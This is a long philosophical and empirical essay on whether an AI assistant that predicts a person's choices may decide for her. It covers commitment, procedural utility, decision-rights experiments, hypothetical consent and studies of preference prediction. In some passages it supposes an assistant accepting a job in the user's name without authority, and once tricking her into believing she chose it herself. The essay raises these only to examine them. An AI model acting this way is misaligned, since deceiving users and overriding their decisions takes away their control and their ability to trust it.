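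Schaab proposes that people who commit hold themselves accountable, much as one person can hold another accountable. If Arnold is standing on Bella's foot, Arnold ignoring her demand to move is different from Bella telling him he can stay. Likewise, Ana could release herself from her commitment instead of breaking it. Schaab concludes that commitments create obligations to oneself, and that these must be justifiable to other people. That requirement would rule out Jane's cruel reason for becoming a banker.

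Chang could reply that a person's will can differ from her decisions. In Chang's version of the example, Jane thinks of herself as a free spirit and believes she has most reason to paint, but without realising it she has put her will behind financial security. If she became a painter, she might be acting against a reason she was still willing. Chang also suggests testing whether a commitment persists by asking whether the consideration still strikes the person as a reason. If Ana stays at home in August and the research still strikes her as a reason to go, she has failed to live up to her commitment.

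This answers part of Schaab's objection, but Ana could still avoid any failure by withdrawing her commitment first. Schaab's account has a similar problem, because a person who holds herself to something can presumably release herself from it. Neither account explains why Ana shouldn't do so as soon as moving becomes inconvenient. Bratman's idea that people care about governing their lives over time comes closer to explaining this.

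### What the assistant could know on Thursday

If the two posts are on a par and Ana hasn't committed to either by Thursday, neither is better for her that day. An assistant that knew everything relevant would report that they are on a par. It might also know that she will commit to the research post on Friday and will then have most reason to take it. But she doesn't have that reason on Thursday, just as a person who will make a promise on Friday isn't yet obligated to keep it, even if someone foresees the promise.

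If Ana's choice is hard only because she is ignorant, one post is already better, and the assistant might be able to tell her which. If it is hard because the comparison is vague or the posts are incomparable, there is no better post for the assistant to find, as on Chang's view, but those explanations don't imply that Ana would create a reason by choosing. Chang's view is the only one on which there is a reason that the assistant can foresee but Ana has to create.

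Even a perfect prediction that Ana will sign for the research post would not show whether she will commit to it or drift into it. If she signs only because the assistant predicted it, she is probably drifting.

But Ana may have committed to research years ago, since Chang thinks that people can commit unconsciously and without deciding to, as Jane did. Ana may therefore already have most reason to take the research post. The assistant might infer this from how she chose in the past when her given reasons didn't settle the choice, even if she would deny it. Her past choices would be evidence that she had made the commitment, but the commitment would still be what made research a will-based reason for her. The assistant would not have shown that she prefers the research post, since a person can have most reason to take one job and, like Jane, still rank the other higher.

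## Is an outcome worth more to people when they chose it themselves?

Suppose the assistant accepts the research post in Ana's name before Friday, correctly predicting that she would have taken it. She gets the same laboratory, salary and colleagues as if she had signed the contract herself, but she may still feel that she has lost something. If so, she has a reason to choose for herself because she cares about having chosen, whether or not she can create reasons in the way Chang describes.

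### What people get and how they got it

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that people's preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. He distinguished a culmination outcome, which is what someone ends up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how it came about.

In his example, a guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host led her to it. If the host leaves her to find her own seat, she takes a plainer one, because she doesn't want to be the person who grabs the best chair. Someone who recorded only where she sat would think that her taste in chairs had changed. We can avoid this mistake by writing the value of an outcome to her as V(x, c), where x is the result and c is who chose it and how. Her ranking is then

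V(best chair, host chose) > V(plain chair, she chose) > V(best chair, she chose)

The guest likes the best chair *less* if she has to choose it herself, so including c doesn't always favour choosing. Ana's case would be the reverse:

V(research post, Ana chose) > V(research post, assistant chose)

Preferences like this are hard to detect because people who choose for themselves usually get different results. Ana may want to choose only because she doubts that the assistant knows what suits her. Economists call the entitlement to make a given choice a decision right. Here its value to Ana would be instrumental, and would disappear if the assistant always knew what suited her. To show that people also value the right for its own sake, a researcher has to hold x fixed and change only c.

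### Citizens and foreigners in Switzerland

Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, use the term "procedural utility" for the well-being people get from how decisions are made, beyond what they get from the results. They trace it to psychological needs for autonomy, competence and good relations with others. It covers more than choosing for oneself. For example, in a study they describe, people's willingness to accept an award in court-ordered arbitration depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on the award itself.

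Some of the evidence from Frey and colleagues concerns people who make their own decisions. In surveys from Britain, Germany and Switzerland, self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees with similar pay and hours. But the self-employed also tend to have different working days, and as Frey and colleagues admit, no survey can hold everything about a job constant.

In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) tried to separate the value of an outcome from the value of having a say in it by comparing citizens with foreigners in Switzerland. Swiss cantons (regions) differ in how easily citizens can propose a law or force a vote on one. Foreigners live with the resulting policies but generally can't vote on them. If direct democracy leads to better policies, both groups should be more satisfied with their lives in cantons that have more of it. If citizens also value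 having a say, their satisfaction should rise more than foreigners' does.

Interviews with more than 6,000 residents fitted this pattern. After allowing for income, employment and other circumstances, the researchers found that citizens and non-citizens both reported greater satisfaction in cantons with stronger voting rights, but the effect was about three times as large for citizens. If better policies add 1 unit to everyone's satisfaction, a citizen gains 3 units in total, and the other 2 would come from having a say.

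This subtraction assumes that citizens and foreigners benefit equally from the policies. Frey and Stutzer defend the assumption by pointing out that Swiss law sets most of foreigners' economic rights nationally rather than by canton. But citizens vote for policies they like, so more voting could produce policies that suit them better than they suit foreigners, even without discrimination.

Language is a more serious problem. German-speaking cantons tend to have more direct democracy than French-speaking ones, so if German-speaking Swiss people rate their lives more highly, the difference could look like an effect of voting. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) used newer survey data and found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they controlled for language. Comparing citizens with foreigners doesn't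 necessarily solve the problem. Many foreigners grew up with neither culture, so a difference between the Swiss cultures would show up mainly among citizens, just as procedural utility would.

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, also questioned the finding after analysing all 26 cantons. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the effect on everyday happiness disappears once the analysis includes people's satisfaction with democracy. This test is harder to interpret than the one for language, because if voting rights make people happier by making them more satisfied with democracy, adjusting for that satisfaction would hide a real effect. Still, the Swiss data are weak evidence that people value having a say for its own sake.

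Frey and Stutzer also found that having the rights went with greater satisfaction, but using them did not. If this result holds up, people may value being able to decide more than the act of deciding. Ana could then keep most of what she values by letting the assistant handle a decision, as long as she was free to take it back.

### Paying to keep a decision

Laboratory experiments can control the outcome much more closely. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013), Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured how much people would give up to keep the right to decide in a two-player game between a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to run a project. Whoever runs it chooses between two versions, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. That player also chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds.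 Effort costs points, which only the player running the project pays.

The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over, without knowing what effort the agent has chosen. If the agent's effort is at least that high, he runs the project, and otherwise she does. She does best to name the effort at which she doesn't mind who decides, because if she names a higher one, she may keep the project when she would rather have passed it on.

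Suppose that in one version of the game she would put in an effort of 50 herself, at a cost of 25 points, and demands at least 60 from the agent. The table shows what she would get in each case if the agent puts in exactly 60 and picks the version he prefers.

| Who runs the project | Chance of success | Her points if it succeeds | Her points if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | 50% | 195 | 75 | 135 |
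| The agent | 60% | 190 | 100 | 154 |

If she cared only about her average points, she would let the agent take over at any effort of 39 or more. By requiring at least 60, she shows she would accept 19 fewer points on average to stay in charge.

But she might have other reasons for her demand, such as her attitude to risk or her concern for what the agent gets. Bartling and colleagues added a second stage to account for these. They turned the two rows into lotteries with the same chances and payments to her and another participant, and asked her for the smallest guaranteed sum she would accept instead of each one. They didn't mention the game or tell her that the lotteries came from her own decisions. Her attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings should affect these sums as they affected her decisions in the game, but she no longer had a decision to keep or give up.

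Suppose that she values the first lottery at 100 points and the second at 116.7. In the game, she had been indifferent between them when the first came with the right to decide. So

100 + value of keeping the decision = 116.7

and keeping the decision was worth 16.7 points to her. That was the average result in percentage terms. Across ten versions of the game, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more highly than the lotteries in which they had kept control. The difference was positive in all ten versions and for 83% of principals, but 16% of them showed the opposite pattern.

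Prices for lotteries can mislead, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students showed when they put high prices on long shots. Bartling and colleagues found no general tendency for the delegation lotteries to offer the larger prizes. When they compared the lotteries' average payoffs, which don't depend on anyone's prices, the gap fell from 16.7% to 7.1%. Attitudes to risk may explain part of that difference, because a principal who keeps control pays for her effort even if the project fails, which makes her worst result worse. The finding that people give something up to stay in charge looks more secure than the exact figure of 16.7%.

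Five versions of the game had exactly twice the payoffs of the other five, and participants valued keeping the decision about twice as much in the higher-payoff versions. The value they placed on choosing therefore grew with the stakes rather than staying at a small fixed amount. But participants earned only about 75 Swiss francs each, so we can't safely conclude that Ana would give up a sixth of her salary to choose her own job.

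The principals also paid more to keep control when their interests were close to the agent's than when they conflicted strongly. This is surprising if people like control because it lets them get their way against others. Conflict makes control more useful, but the experiment had already subtracted that usefulness. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision when it is also good for the other person.

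### What are they paying for?

People may want to keep a decision because they enjoy power over another person, because they dislike being subject to another person's decisions, or because they want to carry out their own decision whoever else is involved. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) separated these motives by varying who would decide if the principal gave up the decision. The experiment was run in France and Japan, and the analysis covered 274 principals. Some faced another person, some faced a bot that acted for no one, and some faced a bot that decided on behalf of a person who only received the payoffs. The estimates imply the following average values for keeping the decision, in points.

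| Who would take over | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41 | 19 |
| A bot | 37 | 41 |
| A bot acting for a person | 42 | 31 |

If people wanted power, they should have paid more when the bot was acting for a person, because their own decisions would then affect someone. They didn't reliably do so in either country. If they disliked being subject to another person, they should have paid more to keep the decision from a person than from a bot acting for one. There was no sign of this in France, and in Japan the difference, though uncertain, was in the opposite direction. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the main motive was "self-reliance", the desire to carry out one's own decision.

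But Ferreira and colleagues measured self-reliance as whatever people gave up to keep the decision from a bot. If the method leads everyone to demand too much effort before delegating, that error would count as self-reliance too. They ran extra treatments to check whether people were avoiding the bot's randomness, and found they weren't. They also mention a differently designed experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which independence from other people did matter, so the motive may depend on the situation.

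The bot also differed from Ana's assistant in that it chose its effort at random and always picked the version of the project that suited the agent's side. Nobody in these experiments could hand a decision to a machine that would choose exactly as they would have. That would be a better test of whether people still want to decide when a perfect forecaster could do it for them.

The results could also come from what the psychologist Ellen Langer in 1975 called an "illusion of control", in which people become more confident of a good result when they are personally involved, even if their involvement makes no difference. A principal with this illusion might think her project had a better chance of success than the stated one. She would then be overestimating x, not valuing c. To check, Bartling and colleagues asked principals what they would pay to roll the dice that settled their lotteries,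 instead of watching the experimenter roll them. About 91% would pay nothing, and the rest were no more attached to keeping decisions in the game.

The illusion is therefore unlikely to explain the laboratory results, where everyone could see the odds. It may matter more outside the laboratory. Nobody can tell Ana the chance that her research will succeed, and she may overrate her own judgement about it. She could then seem to want to choose for its own sake when in fact she mistakenly believes she would choose better than the assistant.

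Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper also titled *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, give another reason to suspect that some of the premium is a mistake. They repeated the experiment in Cologne, where 60 people playing alone valued the delegation lotteries 17.0% more highly, almost exactly the original figure. They also had 30 pairs play as principals. The two members of each pair could chat online and had to agree on every decision. The average for pairs was 17.6%, but it varied with how well the members had worked together:

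| Principals | Number | Average premium for control |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 60 | 17.0% |
| Pairs without reported conflict | 21 | 8.6% |
| Pairs with reported conflict | 9 | 38.7% |

Perhaps talking the decision over helped the harmonious pairs notice that they were giving up money for nothing. That would be a problem for the view that people value control for its own sake, because a considered preference should persist after discussion. But sharing a decision also makes it less one's own, so each member may have had less to lose by delegating. Buffat and colleagues identified only nine pairs in conflict, from a questionnaire given afterwards, so we can't tell whether quarrelling made people reluctant to delegate or whether people who are reluctant to delegate quarrel more.

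### When choosing makes people feel worse

Sen's guest preferred the host to choose her chair, and people sometimes avoid more serious decisions too. Bartling and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some participants let someone else choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, even though that person had the same financial interests as they did.

In 2004 the psychologists Simona Botti and Sheena Iyengar reported that the benefit of choosing depends on how appealing the options are. In one of their experiments, people tasted yogurts with either pleasant or unpleasant flavourings. People wanted to choose in both cases, but those who chose were more satisfied than those who were given a yogurt when the flavours were pleasant, and less satisfied when they were unpleasant.

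Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar found something similar in a far more serious setting in 2009. They interviewed American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents usually made the decision, while in France the doctors did. The American parents expressed more guilt and distress. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined being in this position, and those who had to make the decision again felt worse. They seemed to suffer from seeing themselves as the cause of the death, but they still didn't want to give the decision up.

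These studies measure two different senses in which an outcome can be "worth more" to someone. The experiments on decision rights measure what people will give up to choose. The yogurt study and the interviews measure how people feel afterwards, and the Swiss study measures their life satisfaction. A parent could prefer to make the decision and still feel worse for having made it. If she failed to foresee the guilt, her preference may rest on a mistake, and a good adviser would warn her. But she may foresee it and think that bearing it is part of being the child's parent. In that case, her distress doesn't show that she was wrong to want the decision.

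### An assistant that takes choosing into account

If Ana values having chosen, a preference model that ignores c will misrepresent her, but nothing prevents a model from including it. Suppose the assistant always knows which result is best for her. Let d be the extra value that a result has for her if she chose it, q the chance that she would pick the wrong one, and L what she would lose by doing so. Compared with having the assistant choose, choosing for herself gains her d and costs her qL on average. The assistant should leave the choice to her when

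d > qL

With d = 1 and L = 5, the assistant should leave the choice to Ana as long as she has less than a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If d is negative, as it might be for a terrible medical decision, then by the formula the assistant should take over even if she would never make a mistake. The formula covers only what Ana would get out of each arrangement, not whether the assistant is allowed to take over.

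The assistant might have trouble learning how much Ana values choosing for herself, because she has made nearly all her important choices herself. A model could fit the record of her life perfectly while attributing everything she values to the results. To separate the value of choosing from the value of the results, the assistant would need to know how she felt about things others chose for her, such as the school her parents picked or the rota a manager imposed, or it could ask her.

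All of this is consistent with the evidential view. Someone who wants to climb a mountain can't get what she wants by taking a helicopter to the summit, even if she would certainly have reached the top on foot. Climbing is part of what she wants, but she wanted to climb before she set out. Ana's preference for choosing the post herself can likewise exist before Friday.

The argument therefore applies to Ana only if she has this preference, which would give her a reason to decide for herself. A sixth of the principals in the original experiment showed no sign of it. Someone like them who trusted the assistant completely would lose nothing of this kind by letting it choose.

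### Would the feeling of having chosen be enough?

Suppose the assistant accepts the research post and then tricks Ana into believing she accepted it herself. If she values only the *feeling* of being in charge, she has lost nothing. Frey and colleagues define utility in terms of pleasure, pain and satisfaction with life, so on their account a perfect illusion would be worth as much to her as making the choice herself, at least until she found out.

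Bartling and colleagues mention a different idea, Nozick's view that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans, which an illusion of doing so wouldn't achieve. In 1974 Nozick also imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He argued that most of us wouldn't plug in for life because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them.

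We can't tell from the experiments which of these matters to people, because the principals who kept a decision really did have it. But Ana could say on Thursday whether she would mind being deceived in this way. If she would, then she values having actually chosen, and the trick would deprive her of that without her noticing. She would report the same satisfaction either way, so an assistant that learned only from her reports would never find out that it had given her something she valued less.

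## Does a correct prediction carry the authority of a choice?

Suppose Ana is one of the minority who place no value on making a decision themselves. The assistant knows for certain that she would accept the research post on Friday, so it accepts for her on Thursday. She gets what she would have chosen and doesn't mind who chose it. The institute's director could still reasonably ask whether Ana has agreed to come.

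### Acts that change what others may do

In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo imagines someone who is desperate to catch a flight and asks to borrow your car. If you consent, you waive your right that he leave the car alone, so he doesn't wrong you by taking it. A promise creates a duty instead of removing one. When Ana signs her contract, she owes it to the institute to turn up in September. A vote has its effect only together with other votes. Once enough people have voted for a candidate for mayor, she may do things that she had no right to do before.

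Enoch (2017) notes in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that such normative powers have their usual effect only when someone exercises them. Even if polls showed beyond doubt who would win a town's mayoral election, the town would have no new mayor until people voted.

In *The Original Position*, Dworkin describes a painting whose owner would have sold it for $100 on Monday, before he knew it was valuable. Nobody made him an offer, and he discovered its value on Tuesday. Dworkin says it would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

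In that example, the owner never agreed and has also changed his mind. To separate the two, suppose a dealer is certain, correctly, that the owner would accept $100. On Monday, while the owner is out, the dealer leaves the money and takes the painting.

| | The owner agreed on Monday | She would have agreed, but nobody asked |
|---|---|---|
| Whose painting is it on Monday night? | The dealer's | Hers |
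| What if she learns on Tuesday that it is valuable? | She has normally lost it | She can demand it back |
| What if the dealer has second thoughts on Tuesday? | He normally can't get his money back | He can return the painting and take back his $100 |

The dealer's certainty doesn't change any of these results, though it may affect how we judge him. According to a passage in the House of Lords' *Hinks* judgment, taking someone's property is not dishonest under English law if the taker believes that the owner would have consented had she known the circumstances. So the dealer may not be a thief, but he still doesn't own the property.

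### Three reasons to want a choice

Whether a forecast could replace a choice depends partly on why people want to choose. In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon describes three kinds of value that choosing can have, but doesn't claim the list is complete.

Choices have predictive value because they tend to get us what we want. A diner usually does well to order for himself because his choice is a good guide to what he will enjoy. It is a worse guide if he is drunk or trying to impress his friends, and if the food is unfamiliar, a friend who knows the cuisine might order better for him. A perfect predictor of his enjoyment would do better than either of them. But a machine that predicts only what he would *choose* will order the same very spicy dish he would have ordered to impress his friends, so it can equal the predictive value of his choice but not exceed it.

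Choices also express the person who makes them. Scanlon calls this their demonstrative value. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself because he wants it to reflect his feelings and the thought he has given it, even though she would probably prefer a present she picked. If a predictor bought the same present, it would match his taste but wouldn't show that he had taken any trouble. Scanlon feels even more strongly about choosing his career and where he works.

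Sometimes people would rather not express themselves through their choices. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer that the result not depend on how he weighs merit against loyalty. Leaving the decision to a machine that copied his judgement would hardly help, because it would favour the friend whenever he would.

A choice has symbolic value when being allowed to make it implies something about a person's standing. If people normally make a decision for themselves, taking it away from one person suggests that she is less competent than the rest. Scanlon might order his own dinner, and risk a worse one, to avoid publicly admitting how little he knows about food and wine. Whether a predictor would threaten this value depends on how people use the predictor. Ana could fairly take offence if the institute acted on a forecast for her but let other recruits sign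 for themselves. If all the recruits had asked it to act on forecasts, nobody would have been insulted.

Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, argues that for this reason the opportunity to choose can matter even to someone who won't use it. A patient may gladly leave a decision to her doctor, and he doesn't demean her by making it, but he may if he never offers her a choice that he would offer to others. Walker adds that doctors aren't giving patients a real choice if they will respect only the choices they agree with. By that standard, an assistant would not be giving Ana a choice if it asked for her decision but would follow its own forecast whenever the two differed, though she might never find out if its forecasts were perfect, since the two would then always match.

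### Having a say and living by one's commitments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own. Enoch thinks people use "autonomy" for two different values, sovereignty (having the last word on a matter) and non-alienation (living in line with one's deep commitments).

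Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a family dinner. He asks for the salt, but his daughter is worried about his health and won't pass it. Nothing he deeply cares about depends on how salty his food is. Still, if she keeps refusing once he has insisted, she is overriding him on something that is his to decide.

To show what non-alienation adds, he compares two conscious patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. One is afraid of needles and may wish he weren't. The other is a Christian Scientist whose refusal comes from a faith central to how she sees herself. A doctor who went ahead would override both patients, but only the Christian Scientist would also have her deepest commitments violated.

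Enoch argues that whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why we wanted the actual consent. A thirsty person wants water to quench her thirst, and water she would have had in other circumstances won't do that. If we want someone's consent in order to treat her in line with her commitments, hypothetical consent can sometimes replace it, because her commitments are real even though the agreement isn't. But if we want her consent because the decision is hers, what she would have decided can't replace it. Enoch thinks this explains why hypothetical consent seems unable to make sex permissible. It also explains what is wrong with a dictator whose policies fit all his subjects' deep commitments but who gives them no say.

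The dealer who takes the painting violates the owner's sovereignty but probably not her non-alienation, since she would have sold it for $100. The case would be different if the painting had been her grandmother's and she had resolved to keep it, but the dealer knew she would give in because she was short of money that week. Although he would have predicted her choice correctly, he would be wrong about her commitments. Enoch considers a similar case, in which a believer would abandon his principles when facing death, and is unsure whether other people should be guided by the believer's commitments or by his hypothetical choice.

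If the research post fits Ana's deep commitments, the assistant serves non-alienation by accepting it for her, but not her sovereignty, because she had no say. If the assistant knows only that she would sign, it can't be sure of serving non-alienation either, because she might sign out of exhaustion.

The assistant could accept the post and give Ana a day to cancel. But Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, argues that full autonomy requires more than having the final say and getting an outcome that fits one's commitments. He imagines keeping kosher but having a weakness for bacon, and eating at a cafeteria whose owner puts the bacon where he is less likely to notice it. He can still take the bacon, and not taking it fits his principles, but he keeps to them largely because of where the owner put it, not because he made the decision. Similarly, if Ana lets the day pass out of inertia,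 the assistant's default may explain the result better than anything she decided. This worry mostly disappears if she thinks the acceptance over and decides not to cancel.

### Agreements that nobody made

Dworkin's painting example comes from his criticism of the philosopher John Rawls, who defended principles of justice as those people would agree to if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual contract is a reason in itself, and it can bind someone who misjudged his own interests when he signed.

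Dworkin compares Rawls's argument to a dispute at poker. Halfway through a hand, two players find that a card is missing from the deck. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player can say that the second would have agreed to abandon the hand if asked before the game. That draws attention to how fair the solution is, but if it is fair, the second player should accept it for that reason, and his hypothetical agreement gives him no further reason.

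Enoch replies that hypothetical consent can matter even when there are further reasons behind it. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, but knowing that it is soluble may be enough to explain what it does in a living thing. Likewise, a doctor treating an unconscious patient may need to know only that she would consent, and not whether she fears death or wants to finish a philosophy paper. Dworkin himself accepts that a doctor may rely on what such a patient would have agreed to. But the dealer could have waited for the owner to come home, and the assistant could have asked Ana.

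In *Normative Consent and Authority*, David Estlund raises a different challenge to the idea that authority requires actual consent. Most people accept that consent sometimes doesn't count. Handing your wallet to a threatening robber, for example, doesn't make it his (Enoch 2020, *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*). Estlund asks why a refusal should always count, even when refusing is wrong.

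Suppose Jen has told Len that she will help him clean the garage on some Saturday soon, and he wants her to follow his instructions tomorrow. If she has no other plans, she may be morally required to agree. On Estlund's theory, her refusal would then be null, and Len would have the same authority as if she had agreed, even if he never asked. Asking would have given her only a trivial choice, since her refusal would have had no effect.

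Estlund's theory doesn't help Ana's assistant, because it depends on what a person *ought* to agree to, not on what she would agree to. Ana may permissibly take either post, and Estlund thinks a person's actual consent decides such cases. He also accepts that some wrongful refusals are still binding. For example, if your dog wanders into a neighbour's yard and is in no danger, you may have to stay out even if the neighbour refuses you entry out of spite. Estlund suggests that people have a stronger interest in controlling what others do to them than in avoiding duties, but he admits that he hasn't explained exactly which wrongful refusals are binding.

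### If the answer is certain

Someone could accept that consent normally requires an act and still think the act is pointless when its result is certain. With a perfect forecast, the institute will learn nothing new from Ana's signature, so waiting for it looks like a formality. People can also consent with very little thought. Scanlon, in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" to install an update without reading the terms. A perfect forecast could reflect far more of what he cares about than that click does.

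Some people already like the idea of skipping the act for small purchases. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, found that most people rejected "predictive shopping", which relies on data about their previous choices, and preferred to choose actively. But nearly 30% liked the idea of a home system that would buy routine goods such as soap without their explicit approval, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Thoughts on predictive shopping?*

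A formality can change people's status without telling anyone anything new. The guests at a wedding know what the couple will say, but the couple aren't married until they say it. A critic could reply that we could change the rules so that a forecast, if it were certain, would be enough to marry or employ people. Whether we should do that depends on what those people would lose.

One thing they would lose is the power to refuse. Dworkin's poker player might have agreed to the other player's rule if he would otherwise have missed the game, but nobody insisted on it beforehand, and he can say that he was lucky. The owner of the painting would take $100 if the dealer refused to pay more, but if he has to ask her, she can hold out for $150. If he could act on a forecast of what she would accept, he could choose whichever hypothetical offer suited him best. This is a strong reason not to let people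 act on forecasts about offers they never made. It is weaker in Ana's case, because the institute has made her a real offer and she will certainly accept it, so her power to refuse may protect little more than her standing.

Ana could also change her mind before Friday, but this is mainly a reason to doubt that forecasts are ever certain, since a certain forecast already allows for everything she will think of by then. The argument is more persuasive if she has regrets in August. The institute can say that she took on the duty herself if she signed, but only that she would have taken it on if the assistant accepted without her authority. The critic may answer that she is no worse off than if she had signed, but that doesn't give the institute a claim on her, just as a thief still owes you the money he took even if you would have lost it at cards that evening.

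Scanlon's work suggests another answer, that people should be answerable for how their lives go. In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon observes that we can ask someone to justify a decision but not her height, because her decision depended on how she assessed her reasons. If Ana signs, her parents can ask why she thought the research was worth leaving for. If the assistant accepts for her, she can tell them what her reasons would have been, but she never judged those reasons good enough. The weakness of this answer is that people are also answerable for decisions made for them that they let stand. If Ana learns on Saturday what the assistant did and decides to go, her parents can question that decision instead. Answerability may require her to decide at some point, but not necessarily before the assistant acts.

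How much these weaknesses matter depends on a question Enoch leaves open in his 2017 article. Sovereignty may be valuable in itself, or it may matter only because people who have the last word usually live by their own commitments. If it matters only for that reason, a perfect model of Ana's commitments would remove much of the point of asking her. The salt example can't settle this, because Enoch's daughter refuses something he has actually asked for, whereas the assistant would never go against what Ana would say.

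Enoch takes a better test from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. A good preference model would predict the resentment, so you would know to ask. If the colleague wouldn't mind either way, borrowing the book seems harmless, and so does letting a machine order the soap. But suppose you take the book without asking because you correctly predict that he would have lent it to you until Friday, and on Wednesday he wants it back. You have to return it, whereas if he had promised it to you until Friday, you could hold him to that.

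## How well can AI predict a person's choices, and may it speak for a patient?

So far, we have assumed that Ana's assistant is as accurate as each argument requires. Real models of individuals are much less accurate, and researchers have most closely studied their use for patients who, unlike Ana, can no longer say what they want.

### Measuring a model against a person's own consistency

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues, at Stanford and Google DeepMind, built models of 1,052 people. An AI interviewed each person for two hours about topics including their childhood, career and political views. A language model with access to the interview then answered a long social survey as it predicted that person would. The participants took the survey themselves, and took it again two weeks later because people don't always repeat their own answers. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient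 Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' answers matched people's answers about 85% as often as people's two sets of answers matched each other.

This figure is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = how often the model matches the person ÷ how often the person repeats her own answer

If people repeat their answers 80% of the time and a model matches 68% of their answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. It seems fair not to penalise a model for missing answers that people wouldn't give again. But the score is easy to misread, because guessing scores far above 0% and a very good model can score above 100%.

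Suppose Ana answers a long list of yes-or-no questions. She has a usual answer to each, which she gives 90% of the time, and otherwise she slips. If she goes through the list twice, her answers will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions.

| Predictor | Questions on which it picks her usual answer | Answers it matches | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% | 61% |
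| A middling model | 75% | 70% | 85% |
| A model that knows all her usual answers | 100% | 90% | 110% |

So a model with a normalised accuracy of 85% could get Ana's usual answer wrong on a quarter of the questions. Guesses are right less often when questions have more possible answers, so the same 85% is more impressive on surveys that offer more choices.

### Noise, change or construction?

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) studied choices similar to Ana's. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of life stories that differed in income, career, family, length of life and other respects, and said which life they would prefer for themselves. When they saw the same pair four weeks later, they chose the same life 74% of the time. It isn't obvious why they chose differently the rest of the time.

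Abdel Haq and colleagues treat the other 26% as noise. They assume that people follow their true preferences in about 70% of choices and otherwise choose at random. Both of a person's choices then follow those preferences 49% of the time. In the remaining 51% of cases, the two choices agree half the time by chance, which brings total agreement to about 74%.

The same total could arise even if nobody chose at random. People might have changed their minds about 26% of the pairs during those four weeks. Or they might have had no existing ranking of the two lives and formed one each time from whatever details caught their attention. The order of the two stories affected which one people chose, which hints at the second explanation.

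Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking people more often and in different settings. If people slip at random, they should contradict themselves about as often after a day as after a month, as long as they don't remember their earlier answers. If they change their minds, contradictions should become more common with time, and the new answer should last. If they construct their answers, those answers should depend on the setting, such as what they were just talking about. A model can't predict random slips and doesn't need to. It can track changes of mind if it has recent information. But if Ana constructs her answer, even a model that predicts it in every setting may not reveal a preference behind it.

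The researchers also gave the pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to choose as a human would, without telling it anything about the individual people. Its choices matched people's 66% to 68% of the time, whereas two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. Dividing the model's match rate by 74% gives a normalised accuracy of about 90%.

It did so well because it was good at picking the life that most people preferred. The researchers estimated that, on average, 20% of people truly preferred the other life in a given pair, and predicting the majority's choice gives the wrong answer for them. Giving the model each person's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight questions on topics such as money, work and risk made no meaningful difference. An assistant like this could have an excellent record and still be wrong about Ana if she wants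 something unusual.

### Learning from a person's own choices

Models predict a person's choices better when they have evidence of how that person chooses. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs, which the researchers used to test the agent.

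| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices were enough to predict a person's other choices as well as the person's own instructions did, but only if those two came from the hard pairs or from pairs that often expose departures from expected utility theory. Easy pairs reveal little about a person because nearly everyone chooses the same way.

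The instructions did worse mainly because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When a language model wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, an agent following those instructions matched 73% of the new choices. People also couldn't tell which method suited them. When they had to decide whether an agent should use their choices or their instructions, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate option, which is not reliably better than chance.

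This fits the evidential view, since people's choices carried information about their attitude to risk that they couldn't express. But the agent didn't discover anything very deep, because a standard economic formula that estimates each person's attitude to risk from the same 13 choices matched 75%. Lotteries are also much more alike than the decisions people make in their lives.

Language models don't always make good use of examples of a person's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a 2025 paper on AI and moral decisions, researchers showed several models 20 of a person's decisions, but this barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. The examples did contain useful information, because a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time.

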